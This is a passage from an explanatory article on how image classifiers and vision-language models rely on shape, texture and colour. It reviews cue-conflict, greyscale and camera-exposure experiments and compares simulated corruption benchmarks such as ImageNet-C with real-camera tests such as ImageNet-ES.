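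| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The plainly trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture weakened but only 28% with local shape disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the earlier experiment had made this look like a bias towards texture. CLIP's results were closest to people's. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's relative accuracy on the 36-tile pictures, but EfficientNet, another CNN with a modern training recipe, kept only 24%.

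The human results also help to show how much of the network's loss was due to missing information and how much was avoidable. On the 36-tile pictures, people lost 24% of their accuracy and the plain ResNet-50 lost 72%. The pictures must still contain enough information to support the human result, which suggests that at least two thirds of the network's loss was avoidable. With texture weakened, people lost only 2% and the network lost 20%, so nearly all of the network's loss was avoidable. Modern training recovered a good part of both losses without changing the network's basic design.

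### Weaknesses of the suppression experiment

Burgert and colleagues chose most of their photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues to the right answer, so weakening one may do little harm. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average relative accuracy with texture weakened was 62%, compared with 80% for the selected photographs. That test also required finer distinctions, so the choice of photographs may not explain the whole difference. Disrupting local shape still lowered relative accuracy more, to an average of 24%, and did more harm than weakening texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, which have distinctive patterns.

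The scoring was also stricter for networks than for people. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, the plain ResNet-50's score on the 36-tile pictures rose from 28% to 36%. The score of ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as people's. Some of the apparent gap between people and networks therefore came from cases where a network ranked the right category first but gave it too low a probability to count.

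Shuffling tiles also adds straight lines where the tiles meet. To measure the effect of these lines, the researchers drew them over unshuffled photographs. With a grid of 64 tiles, the plain ResNet-50 scored 54% on pictures with only the lines and 7% on shuffled ones. The lines alone lowered its accuracy considerably, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines and 35% after shuffling, so the lines account for little of its drop in accuracy.

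The most serious problem is that the alterations differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained in the altered pictures, on a scale where an untouched photograph scores 1. Texture scored 0.52 after the bilateral filter, while shape scored 0.18 after 36 tiles were shuffled. A network that depended equally on both cues could still lose more accuracy from the shuffling, because the shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

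These two numbers are not directly comparable either. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that the shape measure compares edges at matching positions. Moving a whole photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers its score, although the object is just as recognisable. The measure also counts an ear as lost shape when it survives intact inside a shuffled tile, so the 0.18 figure may overstate the damage to shape.

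Jiang and colleagues proposed a common scale based on how well the pictures still separate into categories. They describe each picture with a fixed set of measurements of its patterns and calculate

*J* = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

before and after the alteration. The loss of separability is then

1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original).

The loss of separability is 0 if the categories are as distinct as before and 0.5 if the ratio has halved. They chose photographs by the same protocol and compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which bends the picture to disrupt shape. At equal losses of separability, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion and suggests that the networks depended more on texture than on shape.

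Matching the strengths may not be the only cause of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. Warping bends a cat's ear but does not cut it up, so it may disrupt local shape less than shuffling does. Ordinary blurring removes small details of shape along with texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measure, it leaves 0.66 of the shape, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. The common scale also depends on which measurements describe the pictures, and a network might use information that those measurements miss. Together, the two studies leave unclear whether ResNet-50 depends more on texture or on local shape.

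### Testing each cue alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also criticised the original experiment in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, but they focused more on how it turns answers into a score. Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the second recognises ten times as many shapes. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

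Another problem is that the original scoring considered only 16 categories. A network whose first choice was "rabbit" and second choice was "cat" would be scored as answering "cat", because "rabbit" was not on the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet class, the average accuracy of CNNs on the conflict pictures fell from 20% to 4% for shape and from 30% to 21% for texture.

Their replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive texture. For a shape picture, software finds the object, smooths its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them.

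The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes:

score = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of pictures and *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct class for picture *i*. A first place contributes 1, a second place 0.5 and a hundredth place 0.01. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a network can do well or badly on both.

In surveys with 88 participants, people named the correct class for 99% of the new shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures. For the old conflict pictures, they named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. This supports the suspicion that many of the old textures were hard to recognise.

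On the new pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture. It was therefore about equally good at using either cue, although a network of the same kind had looked strongly biased towards texture in the conflict experiment. The network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected from its design.

Kim and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist deliberate attacks, in which small changes to a photograph are designed to cause errors. Training against the strongest version of one type of attack raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict pictures from 22% to 74%. On the new pictures, however, its shape score fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture score from 0.57 to 0.50, so the network with the higher shape bias was worse at recognising shapes.

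REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture scores come from different classes, so their balance partly depends on whether the shape classes, such as hourglass, are easier to recognise than the texture classes, such as strawberry. Its shape pictures are white contours on black, which look nothing like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had turned to style transfer to avoid this problem. The average CNN ranked the correct class first for only 46% of the shape pictures.

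The evidence that the new test works better is also limited. Kim and colleagues tried it on networks trained in five ways. They expected four of these, such as training on distorted textures, to shift networks towards shape, and the fifth, training against adversarial attacks, to make no difference. The results matched all five expectations, but matched none when the researchers repeated the test with less distinctive classes. The scores may therefore be of little use for a classifier that has to separate similar species or types of vehicle.

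### Why a preference does not predict a loss

The experiments consistently show that training strongly affects how a network uses shape and texture, even when its basic design stays the same. They also show that networks given ordinary ImageNet training perform worse than people when cues are altered or missing. These findings suggest a substantial, avoidable loss of performance, whether ResNet-50 relies more on shape or texture.

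They do not justify using shape bias to predict how a classifier will perform with a new sensor. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with what appears to be the same modern training recipe as the one in Burgert and colleagues' study, so it is possible to compare all three designs:

| Measure | ResNet-50, plain training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on conflict pictures | 22% | 21% |
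| Relative accuracy, texture weakened | 80% | 87% |
| Relative accuracy, local shape disrupted | 28% | 62% |
| REFINED-BIAS shape score | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| REFINED-BIAS texture score | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The networks came from different research groups, so small differences between them mean little. But modern training greatly improved results on images with disrupted shape and on images with only shape, while shape bias hardly changed.

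In the survey of grey and red foxes, for example, the classifier with ideal weights and the one that learned only colour both follow colour when it disagrees with shape, so a conflict test cannot distinguish them. If a neutral value replaces the colour, only the classifier with ideal weights does better than guessing. A conflict test shows which cue has more weight, but how much accuracy the classifier loses without that cue depends on what else it has learned.

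Researchers still use cue conflict to judge new methods. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) reports reducing the texture bias of a ResNet-50 from 55.11% to 29.73%. The starting value is well below the 77.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for the same design, so scores from different versions of the test may not be comparable. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in networks that use language during training, again on its own set of conflict pictures. Neither result shows how much accuracy the networks would keep if a camera failed to record texture.

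A conflict test is more relevant when the new sensor replaces a cue with a misleading one, as when every fox looks grey at night. Both fox classifiers then rely on the misleading cue and do equally badly. A camera that blurs an animal's fur is closer to a suppression test, as long as the smoother fur doesn't look like another species' coat.

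## Experiments that take away colour

Colour is easier to remove on its own than shape or texture. A greyscale copy of a photograph keeps every pixel in place, and it loses only the contours between colours of equal brightness. But a classifier may keep nearly all of its accuracy or almost none, depending on the network, the classes and the values that replace the missing colour.

### Everyday photographs

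In Burgert and colleagues' test with 16 broad categories, removing colour reduced accuracy by almost nothing for people, about 2% for CLIP and 14% for MobileNetV3. People's results show that nearly all of MobileNetV3's loss was avoidable. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier study that also used 16 categories, found small drops in accuracy of 1.88% for people and an average of 4.81% for three networks.

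Converting images to greyscale lowers accuracy more when a network has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes than when it chooses among broad categories. With broad categories, mistaking one breed of dog for another isn't an error, because both are labelled "dog". *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) tested an early CNN called VGG-M on part of ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 72.5% in colour to 48.9% in greyscale.

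In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) ran a much larger comparison. They altered the colours of 49,101 colour photographs from ImageNet's validation set, each in 15 ways, and tested dozens of networks without retraining them. The table gives the percentage of photographs that some of these networks classified correctly. For the last two columns, the researchers kept one colour channel and set the other two to zero.

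| Network | Original | Greyscale | Green channel only | Blue channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 32.6 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 56.4 | 32.8 | 9.9 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 76.8 | 66.5 | 51.3 | 18.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.8 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 61.6 |

AlexNet, from 2012, kept 57% of its accuracy in greyscale, compared with 86% for ResNet and 94% for EfficientNet-B7. Among the EfficientNets, size and image resolution seem to have mattered more than extra training. A version of B0 also trained on extra photographs labelled by another network was more accurate than the ordinary B0 in colour, but kept slightly less of its accuracy in greyscale (85%, compared with 87%).

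Unlike Burgert and colleagues, De and Pedersen made their greyscale pictures by setting the saturation to zero, which gives each pixel the largest of its red, green and blue values. The red and green that both become 60 under the television formula become 200 and 102 with this method. Some colours therefore remain distinct, but vivid ones look unusually bright, and this brightness may have caused some of the errors.

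The single-channel results show how much accuracy depends on the values that replace the missing colours. Green-only and greyscale pictures both hold one number per pixel, and the numbers are often similar because green contributes most to brightness. Yet ResNet classified 67.4% of the greyscale pictures correctly and only 44.4% of the green ones. EfficientNet-B7 classified 76.1% of the same green pictures correctly, so they still contained most of the information, and much of ResNet's extra loss was probably avoidable. Copying the green channel into the other two might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without retraining.

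The wrong answers often matched the tint. Networks tended to classify blue pictures as jellyfish, other underwater subjects or night scenes. When De and Pedersen set every hue to red, the networks favoured classes such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine.

### Classes that lose far more than the average

The accuracy of GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014, fell from 69.8% to 58.9% in De and Pedersen's greyscale test. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) shows that the effect of greyscale on the same type of network varies widely between groups of classes. Accuracy fell by 67 percentage points for dishes of food, 60 for fruits and 43 for vegetables, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles and not at all for seats or electronic equipment.

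Vehicles and furniture come in many colours, so the network had to learn to recognise them by other cues during training. Similarly, according to psychological research summarised in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020), colour helps people to recognise natural objects such as fruit, but makes little difference for manufactured ones such as aeroplanes.

How much accuracy GoogLeNet lost without colour depended on how much an object's colour varied in the training photographs. Its accuracy fell by 84 percentage points for lifeboats and 58 for tennis balls. Both are manufactured, but each nearly always appeared in one colour in training. Much of the loss for lifeboats was probably avoidable, because they have a distinctive shape.

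In one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, of the four units that responded most specifically to strawberries, one detected red objects, two detected dots or bumps, and one detected triangular natural objects. The red detector did not respond to greyscale strawberries or to unripe ones photographed in colour, so the network often misclassified both. When a grower instead wants to tell unripe fruit from ripe, redness is the main difference between the classes, and greyscale leaves only weaker cues such as size and brightness.

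The vizsla and the Weimaraner make a good test of classes that differ mainly in colour. Both dogs are short-haired pointers of similar build, but the vizsla is rust-coloured and the Weimaraner is silver-grey. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives results for both breeds from a channel swap, which rearranges the red, green and blue values. A rusty coat with the values (160, 100, 60) becomes purple (100, 60, 160) or green (60, 160, 100), depending on the swap. A grey coat with the values (120, 120, 120) does not change.

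The table shows how many photographs a CNN called VGG16 still classified correctly after each swap, out of those it had classified correctly before.

| Class | Correct before | Correct after first swap | Correct after second swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vizsla | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Weimaraner | 44 | 41 | 44 |
| Goldfinch | 48 | 0 | 3 |
| School bus | 42 | 4 | 3 |
| Minivan | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| Zebra | 47 | 47 | 47 |

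When colour was removed, the network stopped recognising nearly all the vizslas but still recognised nearly all the Weimaraners. It may well be relying on the Weimaraners' grey coats, which stay grey without colour. The same is true of zebras, which are black and white. The minivan result is better evidence of whether the network relies on colour, because minivans come in many colours.

Greyscale would probably affect Weimaraners and vizslas unequally too. Every dog would look grey, like the foxes photographed at night, so a network that relied only on coat colour would label them all Weimaraners. It would be wrong about every vizsla, but someone who checked only the Weimaraners would not notice a problem.

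After the swap, VGG16 lost at least three quarters of its correct answers in only 80 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Burgert and colleagues ran a greyscale test on all 1,000 classes. Shuffling small tiles did more harm than removing colour in 94.2% of the classes, and smoothing the texture did more harm in 77.6%.

Burgert and colleagues' examples of classes that depend unusually strongly on colour include sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots, which are harder to explain because they have no typical colour. Faults in the labels may explain some of these. As *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* points out, ImageNet has two separate classes for sunglasses, so even a slight change to a picture could switch the classifier's answer from one to the other.

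### The control: a classifier trained on greyscale

To separate avoidable loss from information loss, researchers need a second classifier of the same design, trained on greyscale copies of the same photographs. Three accuracies are then needed:

- *A*: trained on colour, tested on colour
- *B*: trained on colour, tested on greyscale
- *C*: trained on greyscale, tested on greyscale

The information loss is roughly *A* − *C* and the avoidable loss is roughly *C* − *B*. Both classifiers need the same amount of training and the same greyscale formula, or these differences will partly reflect the training and the formula.

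The experiments by Burgert and colleagues and by De and Pedersen do not include this control, and neither do the GoogLeNet and VGG16 tests. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) includes it for face recognition. Networks trained on greyscale faces performed on par with those trained on colour, so *A* and *C* were about equal and the information loss was close to zero. If a colour-trained face recogniser did badly on greyscale pictures, the loss of colour information would therefore not explain its poor performance. This result does not necessarily apply to fruit or birds, whose colours are often more useful for recognition than the colours in a face.

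Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits had a similar control, which also showed almost no information loss.

Automatic colouring provides indirect evidence that classifiers fail to use some of the information in greyscale pictures. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) describes a program that predicts the colours of a greyscale photograph. When a VGG network classified the recoloured pictures, the classes that improved most over greyscale included green snake, orange and goldfinch. The program works only from the greyscale picture and cannot recover the scene's actual colours, so any improvement must come from information that was still in the picture.

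This qualifies the view in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* that colour is necessary to tell green snakes from similar classes, since at least some of the accuracy lost on green snakes was avoidable. But guessed colours can also mislead a classifier, and recolouring made some other classes harder to recognise.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues' second experiment compared three fields, using five datasets from each. The everyday datasets included ImageNet and collections of flowers and pets. The medical datasets covered tissue samples, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The third group contained detailed satellite and aerial pictures. All the classifiers were ResNet-50s trained with basic augmentation.

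Because the datasets had different numbers of classes, the researchers rescaled the results so that guessing scores 0 and accuracy on the original images scores 1:

score = (altered accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose the accuracy of a two-class classifier falls from 90% to 70%. Its rescaled score is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5, which means it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. Its ordinary relative accuracy is 70 / 90, or about 78%, which makes the loss look smaller.

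Removing colour did little harm to the everyday classifiers, but they lost almost all their accuracy when shape and texture were both suppressed, leaving only colour. On average, the medical classifiers lost the most accuracy when colour was missing. The satellite classifiers lost the most when texture was smoothed, but also lost a notable amount without colour.

Laboratories stain tissue and blood to make differences visible as colours. A common pair of stains turns cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink. Two kinds of white blood cell, neutrophils and eosinophils, both have a nucleus divided into lobes, but the grains inside an eosinophil stain a much stronger orange-pink. Converting an image to greyscale preserves such a difference only if the colours also differ in brightness. Doctors also use colour to assess skin lesions, looking for unusual shades or several colours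 in one mole.

Chest X-rays are the exception because they are already greyscale, so the conversion changes nothing. Including them makes the average loss across the five medical datasets misleadingly small. The average for the other four is 25% larger. The retina result deserves less weight because that classifier was right about only 57.5% of the original images, so its rescaled score depends on a small advantage over guessing.

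In satellite images, colour helps distinguish vegetation, bare soil and water. Texture matters because many classes are patterns rather than objects. A residential area, for example, is a repeated arrangement of roofs and gardens, and its outline may be the same shape as a field's.

The classifiers' different starting points may account for some of the gap between fields. The everyday classifiers, apart from the ImageNet one, had learned from ImageNet before training on their own datasets, while the medical and satellite ones started from scratch. Everyday classifiers that also started from scratch depended more on colour and texture. Starting from an ImageNet-trained network reduced the satellite classifiers' losses from missing colour or texture by up to 20%, so some of that loss seems to have been avoidable. The general pattern in each field stayed the same despite these changes in starting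 point.

For the rest, the missing control of training on greyscale images would take little computing time. Burgert and colleagues took about ten days to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one graphics processor, but the medical datasets took between five minutes and three hours each, and the satellite datasets at most 90 minutes. Training greyscale versions of all ten classifiers would take about a day. The results would show whether a pathologist's classifier fails without colour because the diagnosis requires colour or because the classifier never learned to use anything else.

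### A conflicting result for aerial images

In *Impacts of Color and Texture Distortions on Earth Observation Data*, Willbo, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) found that networks were fairly robust to missing colour in aerial and satellite pictures. They trained three networks on a collection of 5,000 images from 44 countries, in which each pixel covers an area of ground 25 to 50 centimetres across. The networks assigned one of eight classes, such as tree or rangeland, to every pixel instead of one class to the whole picture.

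The researchers altered one class at a time. To remove colour from trees, for example, they turned all the tree pixels grey and left the rest of the picture unchanged. To disrupt texture, they randomly swapped the positions of pixels within the trees. Swapping pixels generally reduced accuracy more than removing colour did, and accuracy began to fall when they had moved only 10% to 30% of the pixels, a change that people can hardly see. Greyscale made little difference to accuracy for most classes, but noticeably reduced it for rangeland. Copying the red, green or blue channel into all three also did little harm, in contrast to De and Pedersen's tests, which filled the missing channels with zeros.

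The two studies agree about texture but disagree about colour, possibly because networks can also use an area's surroundings to classify it. A grey wood between a green field and a brown one is still easy to identify. Willbo and colleagues found that their networks relied heavily on such context. After pixel swapping, the networks often still labelled the edges of an area correctly but mislabelled its interior. When the researchers replaced everything outside the chosen class with a uniform colour, accuracy fell sharply, even with no pixels swapped. They did not repeat this check with greyscale.

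The method may also have made the task easier, because the grey area had exactly the outline of the class that the network was supposed to find. A network could use the boundary between grey and colour to locate it. Burgert and colleagues turned the whole picture grey, as a camera that records no colour would. Their result is therefore a better guide to the effect of switching to such a camera, although they tested the labelling of whole scenes rather than individual pixels.

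### Vision-language models

Greyscale has a modest average effect on vision-language models too. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three models 42,078 questions from 12 existing tests, with the original images, then with greyscale copies, then with no image. The last column of the table rescales these results using Burgert and colleagues' method, but replaces chance accuracy with accuracy without an image.

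| Model | Original | Greyscale | No image | Rescaled greyscale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 65.0% | 61.1% | 34.8% | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 68.1% | 63.7% | 37.8% | 0.85 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7 billion weights | 54.7% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 0.86 |

All three models kept about 94% of their accuracy in greyscale, but that figure includes questions they could answer without the image. They lost about 14% of the accuracy that came from the image. Greyscale also changed more answers than the fall in accuracy suggests. The smaller Qwen model gave a different answer to 20% of the questions, but its accuracy fell by only 4 points, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a mistake.

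*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on questions about colour. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Converting the images to greyscale lowered accuracy on most tasks, a loss that no training could avoid when the question is what colour something is. But most models became more accurate at finding camouflaged animals and judging colour illusions, because colour was misleading in those pictures.

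Liang and colleagues also changed the colours in pictures where the question had nothing to do with colour. Each of 493 pictures had nine recoloured versions, and a model scored a point only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, or 69.9% when it reasoned step by step, and the best model, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 86.2%. This measure is strict, because a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 60% of the time. A low score therefore shows that recolouring changes some answers, but the model may still be right about most recoloured pictures.

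*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared the vectors that CLIP uses to represent colour pictures with those for their greyscale copies. The average similarity was about 0.90, where 1 would mean no change in direction. This fits CLIP's small loss of accuracy on broad categories, but it is weak evidence about similar classes, since a small change in the vector can be enough to make CLIP mistake one breed of dog for another.

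These representations can even contain an object's usual colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested five networks of the kind that process images for vision-language models. A simple classifier could predict an object's usual colour from the networks' responses to greyscale pictures. It was right significantly more often than the 14% it would get by always naming the most common colour, though less often than with colour pictures. A network can therefore associate a greyscale banana with yellow because it has recognised the banana. This may help it to name the fruit, but not to tell whether that particular banana is still green.

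## Simulated image damage compared with tests on a real camera

Turning a photograph grey in software imitates one property of a different camera. A real change of camera also alters noise, sharpness, exposure and processing, usually all at once. Researchers can test the effect of such changes by altering stored photographs in software, which is quick and changes one property at a time, or by taking new photographs under controlled conditions, which is slow but includes effects that nobody thought to simulate. The two methods rank networks fairly similarly overall, but can give different results for particular kinds of damage.

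### ImageNet-C and corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created what became the standard software test, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which can come from low light, the randomness of light itself and errors in stored data.
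- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet:

corruption error = Σ *E*ₛ(network) / Σ *E*ₛ(AlexNet)

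where *E*ₛ is the error rate at severity *s* and the sums run over the five levels. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of foggy photographs, and a newer network misclassifies 30%, 38%, 48%, 60% and 74%. The newer network's corruption error is 250 / 350 = 71%.

The newer network may simply be better at classifying all photographs, foggy or not. A second measure, relative corruption error, therefore subtracts the errors on undamaged photographs first. With the rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for ResNet-50 (23.9%) and AlexNet (43.5%), the example gives

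(250 − 5 × 23.9) / (350 − 5 × 43.5) = 98%.

Fog adds almost as many errors for the newer network as for AlexNet. The newer network still has higher relative accuracy, 66% to 53%, because this measure divides accuracy in fog by the original accuracy instead of subtracting errors. A claim that one network is more robust than another can depend on which of these measures the researchers chose.

ResNet-50's corruption error averaged 76.7%, ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. By the relative measure, networks had not become more robust between AlexNet and ResNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions themselves, because a network trained on one type of blur may still fail on another.

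### Later software tests

That rule is hard to follow for models trained on pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C among 400 million web images. Scores on ImageNet-C have also levelled off, so the test no longer separates the best models well. Their replacement test uses six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures. The best of the 58 models they tested matched or beat the best human participants. But these distortions are deliberately unlike anything a camera produces, so LAION-C is a poor test of how models handle sensor shift.

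*CNS-Bench* (2025) replaces the five fixed levels with generated pictures in which snow, fog or an artistic style gradually becomes stronger. The fixed levels are also uneven. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes the pixels. At level 3, the squared pixel error for brightness was roughly 24 times that for JPEG compression. Increasing the colour saturation, which is not one of the main 15 corruptions, changed pictures less at level 3 than at level 2.

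A large change in the pixels doesn't necessarily make an object harder to recognise, so these measurements of damage don't predict the loss of accuracy. They do show that "severity 3" doesn't always mean the same amount of damage. Becker and colleagues also tested object detectors on camera faults simulated in software, and found sudden failures that the usual corruptions don't reproduce.

### Photographing a screen

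In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) showed the same pictures on a screen to five phone cameras and classified the resulting photographs with one network. Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures the network was right on at least one phone and wrong on another. Even processing the same raw photographs with two different programs produced this kind of disagreement for 14% of them.

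ImageNet-ES, the collection made by Baek and colleagues, uses one camera and varies its settings and the lighting. In a dark room, a large screen showed 2,000 pictures, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes, with two ceiling lamps on or off. The camera took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure. It then worked through fixed combinations of ISO (sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture (the size of the lens opening). There were 64 combinations for the half of the pictures set aside for development and 27 for the half used in testing, which gives

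1,000 × 2 × (5 + 64) + 1,000 × 2 × (5 + 27) = 202,000 photographs.

Across the test settings, ISO varies by a factor of 64, exposure time by a factor of 250 and the area of the lens opening by a factor of about 10. Together, these settings can change the brightness of an image by a factor of about 160,000. With only 256 levels per channel, some photographs are bound to be nearly white or nearly black, and no classifier can recover the lost detail.

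The table gives the percentage accuracy on the test pictures. Baek and colleagues chose the "best setting" from the test results, so the last column is somewhat optimistic.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, more data and heavy augmentation | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
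| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B, a transformer | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h, a large version of CLIP | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g, a very large transformer | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 kept 37% of its accuracy and DINOv2-g kept 89%. Both classified the same photographs, so the photographs must have contained enough information for 84.3% accuracy, and most of ResNet-50's loss was avoidable. A good camera setting also helped as much as using a much larger network. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many weights.

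Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for four of these six networks, which is odd because some manual settings were almost useless. The camera's automatic exposure may have worked badly in this particular room, in which case the result would not apply to cameras in general. But automatic exposure did reduce the effect of switching the lamps on or off, which changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, compared with up to 18.2 points at a fixed manual setting.

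The best exposure for a classifier often differed from the one a person would choose. Some photographs taken at ResNet-50's best settings were so pale that people would struggle to recognise the object, while the object was easier to recognise in some taken at its worst settings, where accuracy was around 5%. This finding comes from looking at examples, and Baek and colleagues did not measure people's preferences or accuracy, so it is unclear how common the mismatch is.

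### Whether simulated and real damage agree

Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further in several ways to test whether digital augmentation prepares a network for a real camera. The table shows its accuracy after each kind of training, in per cent.

| Further training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, cropped and flipped | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with heavy digital augmentation | 57.4 | 49.1 |
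| Half the pictures replaced by camera photographs | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Camera photographs and heavy digital augmentation | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Heavy digital augmentation raised accuracy on simulated damage by 6.4 points but did not improve accuracy on the real photographs. The network with the best ImageNet-C score was not the best one for this camera.

However, the further training used only 1,000 source pictures, and the camera photographs came from the same room, screen and camera as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning that setup. In the earlier table, the ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation did much better on real photographs than the plain one, but this may be because its training collection was larger.

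In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both software-damaged pictures and real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across networks, average performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.759. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

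The correlation between simulated brightness and real night was only 0.270, possibly because the usual brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker.

These correlations measure whether the same networks do well on both tests. They don't show that the losses are the same size, so even the snow test cannot predict how many errors a particular car's camera will cause. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of robot mapping, similarly compares simulated and real tests by whether methods fail and how they rank, without expecting equal errors.

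### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

If a classifier fails on images from a new sensor, a detector of unfamiliar input might still warn the operator. Such detectors score each picture by how closely it resembles the training data. In Baek and colleagues' tests, the scores clearly separated ordinary ImageNet pictures from pictures of textures that belong to no ImageNet class, but scores for the ImageNet-ES photographs were spread across the whole range between the two.

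Part of the problem is deciding which photographs a detector should reject. Many were still easy to classify, so rejecting them all would be wasteful, but accepting them all would be dangerous because the classifier gets some wrong. Baek and colleagues therefore also judged detectors by whether they accepted the pictures that the classifier got right and rejected those it got wrong.

By that standard, the classifier's own softmax confidence did better than ViM, a newer detector that is better at spotting new classes. ViM even rated photographs as more familiar when the classifier's accuracy approached zero. An almost black photograph may contain few features, so a method that detects unfamiliar features can miss it. In a wildlife survey, such a detector could flag a wolf, which is not on the list of species, but accept a photograph of a fox that is too dark to identify.

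### What a screen cannot reproduce

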